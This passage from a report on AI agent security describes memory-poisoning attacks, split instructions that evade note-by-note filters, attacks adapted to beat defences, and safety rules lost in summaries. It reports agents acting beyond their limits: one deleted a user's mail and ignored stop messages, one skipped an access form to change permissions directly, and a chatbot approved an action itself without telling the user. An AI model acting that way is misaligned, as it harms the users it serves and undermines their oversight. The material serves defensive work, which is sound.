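| Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues | Hospital-records agent with GPT-4o-mini | Uses the agent normally | Empty, then six genuine entries | 62% when empty, 7% with six entries |

Pulipaka and colleagues' range is wide because models differ in what they will save. An attack succeeds only if the agent saves the planted memory, retrieves it and uses it, so the rates for the three steps roughly multiply. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, the rates were about 89%, 95% and 80%, or 67% overall. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they were 6.5%, 94% and 60%, or about 4% overall. Claude's advantage came almost entirely from refusing to save the memory.

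The same team tried some attacks on public websites and planted the memory in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude and 22 of 25 on Kimi. These attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the counts show that the live products were vulnerable but are weak evidence of how often a typical attack would succeed.

Six genuine entries were enough to defeat most attacks on the hospital agent, but the conditions favored the defense. The agent retrieved only the three entries whose spelling was closest to the new query, and two of the six genuine entries concerned the patient under attack, so they displaced the false one. In a later test in which the agent retrieved ten entries, attacks succeeded 38% of the time.

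A message about a changed address doesn't have to compete with older entries in this way, because it is meant to replace them. Torres and colleagues' agents had a week of emails and meetings in memory and were still easy to fool. Long use alone won't make the shop's agent safe.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that planted memories pushed 55% to 67% of responses toward the attacker's target. Memories that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those a user typed in, which is a good reason to record where each memory came from.

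### Why a split instruction passes inspection

An attacker can also divide an instruction into harmless-looking parts. In an example from IMDA, one note is an instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another is an instruction to export any such combined dataset to an external backup location. When the owner next asks for a financial report, the agent follows both notes and sends the shop's accounts to a stranger.

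A filter that examines notes one at a time would probably accept both. The first note contains nothing about sending data, and many careful bookkeepers would approve of it. The second concerns a dataset that doesn't exist yet, and external backups are common. The theft appears only when the notes are read together, possibly weeks after the second one arrived.

Checking every pair of notes would catch this example, but an agent with 500 notes has 124,750 pairs, and an attacker could split the attack across three notes. It is easier to catch the attack when the agent acts, because the file and destination are known by then. A limit on outside addresses would block the export whatever the notes contained.

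### Screening what goes in and what comes out

Ordinary prompt-injection filters are bad at detecting memory poisoning. When Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for injections, it caught 85% of the hostile messages that contained commands but only 6% of those that contained politely worded false claims.

The paper's own defence, AM-Sentry, checks memories before the agent saves them and again on retrieval. It has three levels of strictness. At the middle level, a model scores each memory's origin, *o*, from 0 (unknown) to 1 (the user), and its type, *t*, from 0 (a plain fact) to 1 (an instruction). AM-Sentry then calculates a risk score, *t* × (1 − *o*), and rejects any memory that scores 0.6 or more. It also rejects memories that don't seem useful.

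An instruction in an untrusted email has a type score of 1 and an origin score of 0.2, so its risk is 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the program rejects it. But contact information has a type score of only 0.1, so the thief's change of address would have a risk of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and pass easily, although it is one of the most damaging notes the shop could receive.

At the strictest level, one model checks directly whether a memory could redirect messages or leak information, and a second checks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. This cut the share of poisoned memories saved to an average of 15% with three of the four models tested, but the small Llama 3.1 8B model still let in 77%. Adding the check at retrieval brought the success rate of complete attacks below 12% for the three stronger models and to 20% for Llama. For the memory system that Torres and colleagues report in most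 detail, answer accuracy usually fell by 0.04 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

Those attackers did not know about the defence. When Pulipaka and colleagues tested attackers who did, the attacks succeeded much more often. Carefully optimised instructions against saving memories from documents reduced successful writes to 6% with Kimi K2.6, but attacks adapted to those instructions succeeded 65% of the time. With GPT-5.5, adapting the attacks raised the success rate from 1% to 15%.

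A model's own confidence is a poor test of whether to trust a memory. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had models give each candidate memory a trust score. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 candidates, which left the agent with no memory. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82, including 54 poisoned entries with perfect scores.

### Remembering a claim without acting on it

ZoneClaw, a defence by Ma and colleagues, lets the agent save suspicious claims but restricts what they can affect. It divides memory into a policy store that only the owner can change, a trusted store of information the agent may act on, and an untrusted store for outside claims and their sources.

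It also divides the agent into four roles:

- The observer reads outside content and records claims in the untrusted store, but cannot act on anything.
- The gatekeeper can move a claim into the trusted store if the policy or existing trusted information supports it.
- The planner breaks the owner's request into steps, using only the policy and trusted stores.
- The executor carries out those steps, and it cannot see the untrusted store either.

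In the shop, the new address would go into the untrusted store. The gatekeeper would find nothing to support it, so the executor would keep using the old address. If the supplier really had moved, the owner would have to confirm the change, which is a reasonable amount of work for an update of that kind.

ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480, and the agent completed its ordinary task in 458. In a separate test, the gatekeeper accepted all the harmless facts in all 30 trials, so it was not simply refusing everything. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded in 97 of 120 trials without a defence, 82 with the watcher from *ClawKeeper*, and none with ZoneClaw. Ma and colleagues had to adapt the watcher for this test, so its developers might have got better results with it.

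They also tested split instructions like those in IMDA's example. These worked in all 15 trials against ordinary OpenClaw and in none of 15 against ZoneClaw, because each part needed its own support. With only 15 trials, though, a defence that failed one time in ten would still have about a one in five chance of a perfect result. The prototype also separates the roles only through their contexts and tool settings, with no operating-system barrier between them, so a role that got around its tool limits might reach the wrong store.

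### When a summary drops the safety instruction

Memory can also fail by losing information. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so when a session gets too long, the harness usually has a model summarise it and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was big enough to trigger compaction. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the agent lost the instruction and began deleting her mail. It ignored several messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to stop it. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *Incident 1542*, based on her report.

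Yue was not certain of the cause. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had removed all the "be proactive" lines she could find from the agent's standing files and thought she might have missed something. But experiments have since shown that compaction can cause this kind of failure.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, followed by a long stretch of routine work and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was in the context. After the context was summarized once, they broke it 30% of the time, compared with 47% for models that had never received it. In a check on five of the models, the violation rate was zero when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

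Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for rules against actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. The shop's rule about new suppliers is the kind that a summary is likely to omit.

Chen deliberately used short summaries, so 30% may be too high for a harness that allows longer ones. Summaries kept 88% of rules when the limit was 300 words, but only 23% when it was 15 words. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a standard summarising method also lost rules. On programming tasks with three rules against cheating, an average of about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times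 as often as they lost descriptions of what to build.

Summaries may lose prohibitions partly because of the instructions that harnesses give the summarising model. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 of them and found that most ask for decisions and next steps, and a prohibition is easy to leave out of such a list. The paper also describes an opposite error, in which the summarising model adds a plan it made up and the agent later can't tell it from an established fact.

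The simplest precaution is to put important rules where the harness won't summarise them. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which the harness preserved. OpenClaw builds its system prompt partly from workspace files, as Xu and Chen note, so the owner should write her rule about new suppliers in AGENTS.md rather than only in the chat.

For rules given during a session, Chen proposes pinning, in which a program saves the exact wording and reinserts it after every summary. This cut violations to zero and added only about 47 tokens. But the program has to recognise which sentences are rules, and Chen reports that simple pinning still fails in some stress tests. A payment limit enforced by a separate program is safer than either method because it doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

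### Private facts in the wrong place

Accurate memories can also do harm. Suppose an employee tells the agent that she will be away for surgery, so that it can rearrange deliveries. A month later a supplier asks why an order was late, and the agent tells him about the surgery.

Pulipaka and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how often memories turn up where they don't belong. The planted memories came up in 3% to 8% of unrelated conversations and 13% to 18% of unrelated agent tasks. If the employee's surgery came up in 5% of unrelated conversations, and the agent had 40 of those a week, the surgery would enter the context about twice a week, and the agent might mention it. A product that puts every memory in every context would include the surgery in all 40.

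Attackers may also try to extract private information from memory. Wang and colleagues describe an attack, MEXTRA, that gets an agent to reveal private queries stored in its long-term memory. The risk is more serious when users share a memory, because anyone who uses the agent may then be able to extract another person's queries.

The best protection is for the harness to search only the memories that the person asking is allowed to see. The shop could have one memory store for the owner, one for staff matters and one for dealings with suppliers. Then an agent answering a supplier could not disclose the surgery, because the harness would not have given it that information.

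### What it takes to delete a fact

Suppose a customer asks the shop to delete her details. The owner deletes her emails, but copies may remain in the agent's notes, session transcripts, summaries, search index and backups, and in the model provider's logs. When OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, it let users view and delete individual memories, but warned that deleting a chat did not delete the memories taken from it.

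Some copies are hard to recognise. For example, the agent may have turned the customer's request into a general note that people on her street prefer evening deliveries. A search for her name wouldn't find that note, but a search for provenance labels linked to her email would.

Verified deletion would involve finding every record that came from the customer, deleting them, and searching again to confirm that none remained. The model provider would have to confirm separately that it had deleted its copies. The owner would also need a list of deleted records, because restoring an old backup would otherwise bring the customer's details back.

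### Controls that depend on the owner

An agent can safely write many of its own notes, but it shouldn't be able to change its standing instructions without approval. The owner should see the exact change and the source of the request. She probably changes these instructions only a few times a month, so approval fatigue is less of a danger than with individual commands. In OpenClaw, she can get much the same result by giving ownership of the instruction files to a separate account on the computer, so that the agent can read them but not edit them.

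A review screen would suit ordinary notes. Once a week, the owner could check the new ones and their sources. She would probably notice that a supplier's new address came from an unfamiliar sender, but she might well approve both halves of IMDA's split instruction.

Expiry dates are useful for information that goes out of date, such as a delivery schedule, and private facts that the agent needs only briefly. They are a weak defence against poisoning because a new false note starts fully trusted. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues' system reduced trust in memories as they aged, but at a standard threshold it would not have removed any of the 54 poisoned entries.

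Snapshots let an owner return to an earlier version of the agent's memory. IMDA recommends restoring a compromised agent to a known good state, and says that for cloud agents this may have to include long-term memory and databases as well as the machine itself. Choosing a snapshot is difficult because a planted note can lie unused for weeks, so the latest snapshot may already contain it, and going back further loses good notes. Provenance labels would let the owner find when the bad source first appeared, or remove only the notes that came from it.

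### Grades for memory controls

These grades are for December 2026 and mainly concern OpenClaw. The grade for verified deletion is provisional. None of the defences described above includes it, but a survey of products would be stronger evidence.

| Safeguard | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Review of stored notes | Available but optional | OpenClaw keeps them in text files that the owner can read and edit |
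| Approval for changes to standing instructions | Available but optional | The owner can deny the agent's account permission to edit the files |
| Snapshots and rollback | Available but optional | Ordinary backup software can copy and restore the files |
| Rules protected from summarising | Available but optional | The owner can put them in standing files; automatic pinning is a prototype |
| Provenance labels | Specified or prototyped | ZoneClaw and AM-Sentry both use them |
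| Separate stores by trust level | Specified or prototyped | Ma and colleagues have released ZoneClaw's code |
| Automatic screening of memories | Specified or prototyped | Torres and colleagues tested it on five memory systems |
| Expiry dates | Specified or prototyped | Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested trust scores that fall with age |
| Verified deletion | Missing (provisional) | Owners can delete files, but have no check that every copy has gone |

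## What can users be taught, and what should they not have to decide?

Several of the memory controls work only if the shop's owner reviews the agent's notes and approves changes to its instructions. She also has to make decisions about settings, skills and payments while running the shop, so agent designers need to be selective about what they ask her.

### What an owner needs to understand

An owner should know what her agent can access, which is usually more than she would expect from the current task. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks OpenClaw to reply to one email. Besides that email, the agent may use its memory files, a linked calendar and other files on the computer.

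She should also know that other people's words can steer the agent. In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) suggest, as a rule of thumb, that users refuse anything sensitive the agent proposes just after reading a web page or message, unless they asked for it. The rule is easy to remember but doesn't help much with the invoice job, because every payment follows an email.

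Users shouldn't show the agent passwords or anything else they wouldn't send to the model's provider, because the agent may pass on what it reads to that company. In August 2026, *Back to the Future*, from the US standards agency NIST, warned that an agent's requests for more information could also be used to obtain credentials. "Never type a password into the chat, even if the agent asks" is good advice that users can follow without knowing how models work.

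Finally, the user needs a way to stop the agent, and she needs to have tried it at least once. Summer Yue's agent was already deleting her email when she found out that sending it messages didn't stop it. Zheng and colleagues recommend paying the model provider in advance, so that the agent stops when the credit runs out. This prevents a runaway bill but is far too slow to stop a bad payment.

### Choices that few users can make well

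The *OpenClaw Security Engineer's Cheat Sheet* (2026), from the security company Semgrep, includes a sample configuration that sets the sandbox's mode to "non-main", its scope to "session" and its workspace access to "none". These values may be sensible, but few shop owners could say what other values would do. Users also have to revisit the choice. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

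Programmers often choose badly too. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written their own rules letting it run shell commands without asking for approval. Many of those rules let it run any code in Python or another language, which is as loose in Claude Code as in OpenClaw. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

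A course probably wouldn't make the shop owner better at this than professional programmers. She can say which folder holds the invoices and how much she could afford to lose. Someone else should turn those answers into sandbox settings.

### The guidance on offer

In its May 2026 guidance, IMDA asks employers to teach staff what their agents can access and do, but the guidance doesn't include a course for this. IMDA also asks employers to have a person approve high-stakes or irreversible actions.

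The guide by Zheng and colleagues, published in June, is for people without technical training and comes closest to what the shop owner needs. It describes seven risks, matches them with seven steps, and condenses the steps into a one-page card. The last column below gives a judgement of how much of the advice she could follow without help.

| Risk | Main advice | Could she do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
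| Too much access | Run OpenClaw from a standard account, not an administrator's | Probably |
| Malicious add-ons | Install only from ClawHub, and scan everything with a vetting skill | Yes, but the scan can miss things |
| Prompt injection | Turn on the sandbox and refuse sensitive actions she didn't request | Only the second part |
| Mistaken actions | Back up files first and require confirmation of risky steps | Yes |
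| Stolen credentials | Store keys in environment variables and replace them regularly | Probably not |
| Runaway costs | Use prepaid credit and check spending weekly | Yes |
| Faulty updates | Back up, then wait three to five days unless the update fixes a security flaw | Yes |

A companion skill applies some of the settings automatically. This is a good idea in principle, since users don't have to apply those settings themselves. But the researchers offer the skill on their own website, while their guide advises installing add-ons only from ClawHub. Readers who follow that advice would hesitate to install the skill, particularly as some malicious skills have posed as security tools.

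Semgrep wrote six talking points for companies whose staff want to try OpenClaw. They include treating skills as programs, ignoring download counts because people manipulate them, and keeping valuable credentials away from experiments. Another is that the defaults provide "some sandboxing", although Semgrep calls OpenClaw's sandbox optional in the same guide. Two months later, by default, OpenClaw stopped asking about commands. Advice about particular settings goes out of date quickly, which is another reason to teach the few facts that don't change.

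Public bodies have also issued warnings. Zheng and colleagues cite an alert about OpenClaw from China's national computer emergency centre, and guidance on adopting agents, issued jointly by cybersecurity agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

### Whether education changes behaviour

None of this guidance comes with evidence that people who read it behave more safely. Zheng and colleagues leave studies of adoption and effectiveness to future work.

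The nearest evidence comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), in which 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or handling email, with an agent that an attacker had compromised. The study compared three kinds of warning. With a static notice, 8.6% of participants realized that something was wrong, compared with 20% with a persistent reminder and 25% with alerts that interrupted their work. Fewer could say what the problem was (2.7% with the notice and 17% with the alerts).

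Knowing about a danger did little to help people spot it. Participants rated a medical task as the most serious, yet only 7.3% noticed the attack in it. Some who missed an attack trusted the agent more afterward because they took the warnings as a sign of a careful product.

Interrupting users with alerts helped most when checking was easy. In a task involving a cover letter, alerts raised the share who noticed from 6% to 40%, but in the email task the share rose only from 9% to 15%. The shop's invoices are more like the email task, because the owner has to find an old payment or telephone the supplier to check a changed bank account.

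Li, Dai and colleagues see promise in letting people experience a simulated attack. Among those who noticed the attack with the two stronger warnings, over 90% said they would be more careful in future. But they were stating an intention straight after the simulation, and they were the people who had done best in it. A better test would give the practice session to half of a group of owners, then send everyone in the group a harmless fake invoice two months later.

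*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of older kinds of warnings. In a field experiment, people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate, and a large study of browser warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design. These findings probably carry over to agents, because the habit of clicking through is much the same.

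Lessons about recognising danger carry over less well to agents. Anti-phishing training teaches people to distrust messages they didn't ask for, but an agent's owner chose it and gave it the job. A browser warning concerns one website, whereas an agent's request may look harmless and be dangerous because of something the agent did ten steps earlier.

### What approval prompts achieve

Approval fatigue is the habit of granting permission requests without reading them because there are too many. NIST compares it to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends login requests to a victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too often can create the same habit without any attacker. NIST adds that reflexive approvals undermine accountability, which is one of the main reasons for asking a person.

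Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic tested this directly with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

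Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused only six commands that the reviewer would have allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for the reviewer alone.

Anthropic used this study to justify a change to its own product. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding their own files might well do better. The low stakes are less likely to explain the decline during a session, since they were the same throughout. The automatic reviewer also let through 116 dangerous commands, too many for it to be the only barrier. On 14 August, Anthropic made the reviewer the default, in place of routine prompts, for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans.

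People describe their own habits more favorably. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners, and 48% of those who answered the question said they read permission requests carefully. About a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

Attentive users can still approve harmful actions if the prompt doesn't tell them what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, and the prompt was uninformative in 31. The paper's example of an uninformative prompt is a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

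### Why rules set in advance don't solve it

An obvious remedy is to let people set their permission rules once. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action. Another had a model approve routine actions and refer the rest to the user. People in the third group set their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

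The group with its own rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for the group that approved everything and 54% for the group with the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves. They felt as much in control as participants in the other groups.

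An unrequested action isn't always harmful. Nearly everybody approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would welcome. The study also used a scripted day with no real money, and its four categories were broad. Someone who wants to pay suppliers but not buy lounge passes can't express that with a single rule about spending. Yan suggests narrower rules, which for the shop might mean "allow payments to these nine suppliers".

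### Blaming the user

Critics of user education reasonably object that a company can publish a guide, show a prompt, and then say that the customer was warned and clicked "allow", even though the company chose how many prompts to show, how to word them and what happens by default. If more than 80% of paid testers approve a clearly dangerous command, it is hard to call a busy shop owner negligent for doing the same.

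Some controls also don't do what users would expect, and training can't help users with these problems. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June. With a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way within the app to permanently withdraw access to a folder. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser.

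The reply is that no developer can know what each user wants. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would be too strict for a customer of a small specialist travel agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share passport details.

People also care about being asked, even when the result is good. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students most wanted to approve the agent's actions when it was emailing a professor, at 4.65 on a five-point scale. When the agent acted without showing them a preview, they tended to be unhappy even if they rated the result a success, which Pochampally and colleagues call "delegation regret". The study is small and covers one kind of user, but it suggests that a perfectly accurate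 agent would still annoy people if it never asked them anything.

Both sides are right about different decisions. Developers should be responsible for keeping questions clear, rare and necessary, and for every choice that needs technical knowledge. The owner should be responsible for deciding what she wants done and how much risk she will accept. It is fair to hold her to an approval if the screen plainly showed what would happen and she had a realistic chance to check, but few of today's prompts would meet both conditions.

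### Asking less often and more clearly

If the agent asked the owner to approve all twenty tool calls in the invoice job every Friday, she would face more than 1,000 requests a year. She can avoid most of them by approving a bounded plan once: "Pay these six invoices, $4,310 in total, to suppliers you have paid before." NIST mentions approved "flight plans" of this kind as a way to reduce fatigue. The software has to enforce the plan's bounds, so that a seventh payment fails or triggers a new request.

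People seem to engage with plans. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may reject them as a convenient way to revise them, which could explain part of the difference.

An agent should show the user what an irreversible action would do before taking it. IMDA suggests testing this by asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it pauses, shows what it would delete and waits. IMDA wants the system to enforce the pause rather than rely on a written instruction. The agent often doesn't need to ask before taking a reversible action. Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo the action afterwards.

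Permission summaries should describe effects, such as "can spend money", instead of naming tools. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort tools into categories like this. In a test with "never" rules, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked, so it can help write the summaries but shouldn't be the only thing enforcing permissions.

Software could also use repeated answers to suggest standing rules, for example after the owner has approved the same supplier five times. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only show that she is tired. It would be safer to suggest a rule in a weekly review than in the middle of a job.

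For the questions users still have to answer, Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had set. In one example, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asked to send that auditor a file. The recipient was permitted, but the agent had built the file from the raw invoices several steps earlier.

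| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it well helped further, but that gain may be due to chance because each group had so few people. The best screen took twice as long to read as the worst, and people using it still approved a quarter of the unsafe requests. In real use, where unsafe requests are much rarer, people would probably pay less attention. It is reasonable to ask someone to read a screen like this a few times a week, but not twenty times in one job.

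### One prompt, rewritten

Suppose an invoice for $2,400 exceeds the $2,000 limit in the shop's payment check, so the software has to ask the owner. A typical prompt might look like this:

> Run command: python3 pay_invoices.py --week 49
>
> Allow once / Always allow / Deny

It doesn't mention the supplier, the amount or the reason for asking, and "Always allow" would let the script run every week without another question. A better version would be:

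> Pay $2,400 to Hartley Dairy? This is over your $2,000 limit.
>
> You wrote: "Pay the invoices that came in this week."
>
> The money will go to the account you paid on 6 November, ending 0926. This invoice asks for a different account, ending 4471.
>
> You may not be able to get the money back.
>
> See the invoice / See past payments
>
> Don't pay / Hold until I've called them / Pay the account ending 0926

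The new prompt follows the four principles that Hossain and colleagues propose: it repeats the user's own words, gives the exact action, states the combined effect of what has happened so far, and lets the user open the evidence. Salerno and colleagues add that a prompt should make clear whether the user can reverse the action. They want users to be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single step. If the user chooses "Don't pay", the agent shouldn't look for another way to pay.

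Ordinary code should fill in these lines from the payment records, because a model that has read the thief's invoice might describe the new account as routine. No button sends money to the account ending 4471. To pay that account, the owner would have to change the supplier's record herself, preferably after a telephone call. If she is tired and presses the wrong button, the worst result is a late payment or a payment to a supplier she knows.

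### Grades for education and approval design

| Item | Grade in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training materials | Available but optional | Several guides exist, but an owner has to go looking for them |
| Evidence that they change behaviour | Missing (provisional) | Zheng and colleagues left user studies to future work; Li, Dai and colleagues measured intentions |
| Automatic review in place of routine prompts | In general use | The default in Claude Code since August; optional in OpenClaw |
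| Approval of a whole plan | Available but optional | Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work |
| Permission rules in plain language | Specified or prototyped | Yan built a working version and tested the idea with users |
| Approval screens that explain consequences | Specified or prototyped | Hossain and colleagues tested one with volunteers |

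## How can an agent's authority be limited and traced to someone?

Once the shop's owner has approved the payment to Hartley Dairy, the payment service has to decide whether to accept the agent's request. The easiest way for the agent to get it accepted is to log in as her. NIST observed in August 2026 that giving agents personal and work passwords had quickly become common. Developers also give agents long-lived API keys, which are strings of characters that a program sends with its requests so that a service will accept them. They often do this because it is the fastest way to get a trial running.

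### What a borrowed password hides

If the agent uses the owner's password, the payment service's records attribute every payment to her. In an example from Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), a web page tricks an agent into exporting a customer list. The company's logs show an ordinary export by an employee with the right access. The employee can't show that a machine did it, and a dishonest employee could blame the agent for an export he ran himself.

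The password also gives the agent far more access than it needs. An agent that only needs to pay invoices could add new payees or change the account's contact details. API keys tend to be just as broad, and anyone with a copy can use one, because the key doesn't prove who is sending it. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in settings files and logs. To stop the agent, the owner has to change her own password, which also cuts off anything else that relies on it.

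Companies also have trouble tracing an agent's actions to a person. Some customers of Okta, which sells identity software, build agents on API keys and service accounts (accounts that belong to a program instead of a person). Okta's Richard Wainwright says in Computer Weekly's *How IAM providers are preparing for agentic AI* that it is "almost impossible" to connect what such an agent did to the person who asked for it.

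Letting an agent use someone else's permissions is risky even when nobody attacks the agent. *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, from Biometric Update, describes a test of an assistant built to file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the agent skipped the request form and tried to change the permissions directly. If such an agent uses a shared administrator account, the change may well succeed, and the log will show only that account.

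### A permission for one payment

Under a better arrangement, the agent has an identity of its own and receives permission for one payment at a time. The permission takes the form of a token, a short digital record signed by the program that issued it. The Hartley payment might then work as follows:

1. When the owner installs the agent, the harness creates a pair of keys for it. The payment service records the public key as belonging to the shop's invoice agent. The private key stays where neither the model nor any skill can read it.
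2. The owner approves the payment on her phone. Her approval goes to an authorisation server, a program that issues tokens, which the payment service might run itself.
3. The server issues a token for this payment alone.
4. The harness sends the token to the payment service with the payment request, and signs the request with the agent's private key.
5. The payment service checks that the server's signature is genuine, that the token is current and unused, that the agent's key matches, and that the payee and amount in the request are the ones in the token.
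6. It pays Hartley Dairy, marks the token as used, and records both the owner and the agent.

| Field in the token | Content |
|---|---|
| On whose behalf | The shop's owner |
| Who is acting | The shop's invoice agent |
| Where it works | This payment service only |
| What it permits | One payment of $2,400 to Hartley Dairy, account ending 0926 |
| Whose key must sign | The invoice agent's |
| When it expires | Five minutes after issue |

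A thief who copied this token couldn't use it without the agent's private key. Even with both, he could only pay Hartley Dairy the money it was already due. As with the payment check described earlier, nothing in the invoice can change the account number. The earlier check ran on the owner's computer, where a compromised agent might find a way to change it, but the payment service runs this one.

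The connection might fail just after the payment goes through, leaving the agent unsure whether to try again. Biometric Update describes a design for access requests that would also work for the shop. If the same agent resends an identical request, the service returns the original tracking number and does nothing more. Any change to the request needs new approval.

All this depends on the approval coming from the owner. If an agent can click its own "approve" button, the record is worthless. For riskier actions, the same article suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey. A passkey is a login credential stored on a device, which its owner unlocks with a fingerprint or PIN. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Dominic Forrest of iProov argues that passkeys aren't enough, because a service that receives only a passkey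 can't determine whether a human or an agent used it. iProov has released software called HAPS that ties each approval to a live face.

iProov sells face verification, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Much depends on where the passkey is. An agent with control of the owner's computer might manage to use a passkey stored there, but it can't press her finger to her phone. For a $2,400 payment, a tap on a separate device is probably enough.

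The owner shouldn't have to approve each routine bill. She could approve a standing permission once, covering her nine regular suppliers up to $2,000 each, and the server could then issue a single-payment token for each request within those limits.

### Keeping the real key away from the agent

Many services don't accept tokens this specific. The shop's delivery company, for example, may offer only an API key that works for everything. Credential injection reduces the danger because the agent never holds the key.

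The key is stored in a proxy, a program outside the agent's sandbox that relays its requests. When the agent books a delivery, it puts a placeholder where the key would go. The proxy checks that the request is going to the delivery company and that the owner allows this kind of request. It then swaps the placeholder for the real key, forwards the request, and returns the reply. A malicious skill that searched every file the agent could open would find only the placeholder.

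The proxy has to tie each key to one destination. Otherwise an attacker could have the agent send the placeholder to the attacker's own server, and the proxy would attach the real key. The proxy should also remove the key from replies, since a badly designed service might include it in an error message. Egress control must block any other route from the agent to the internet.

This protects the key, but the agent can still use it for anything the proxy allows, and the delivery company still can't distinguish the agent from the owner. Identification was one issue in a dispute between Amazon and Meta in the autumn of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals*, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent from buying on its site, complaining that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta replied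 that the passwords go into secure storage that the model never reads. Even if Meta is right, that answers only the complaint about passwords.

Companies can already buy products, such as Aembit, that keep the keys for other services away from agents. Since October, Aembit has also given employees' personal agents their own identities and short-lived credentials, which a company can revoke without revoking the employee's own. Agent Security Index's *Agent identity & authorization* listed 16 identity and permission tools on 17 November, including Aembit, and two of the 16 were open source or had an open-source edition. The index checks its entries against vendors' sites and other public sources, but its laboratory tests of several products, including Aembit, were still pending.

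### When the agent hires another agent

Suppose one of the nine suppliers is an olive oil producer in Portugal. The shop's agent hires a second agent, run by another company, to find the cheapest way to pay in euros. That agent uses a currency service. Each needs some authority over the shop's money, but each should get less than the one before.

| Who holds the permission | What it allows | Limit | Expiry |
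|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's agent | Payments to nine suppliers | $2,000 each, $6,000 a week | When the owner withdraws it |
| The hired agent | A payment to the olive oil producer | $1,000, once | Tonight |
| The currency service | The same payment, in euros | $1,000, once | Five minutes from now |

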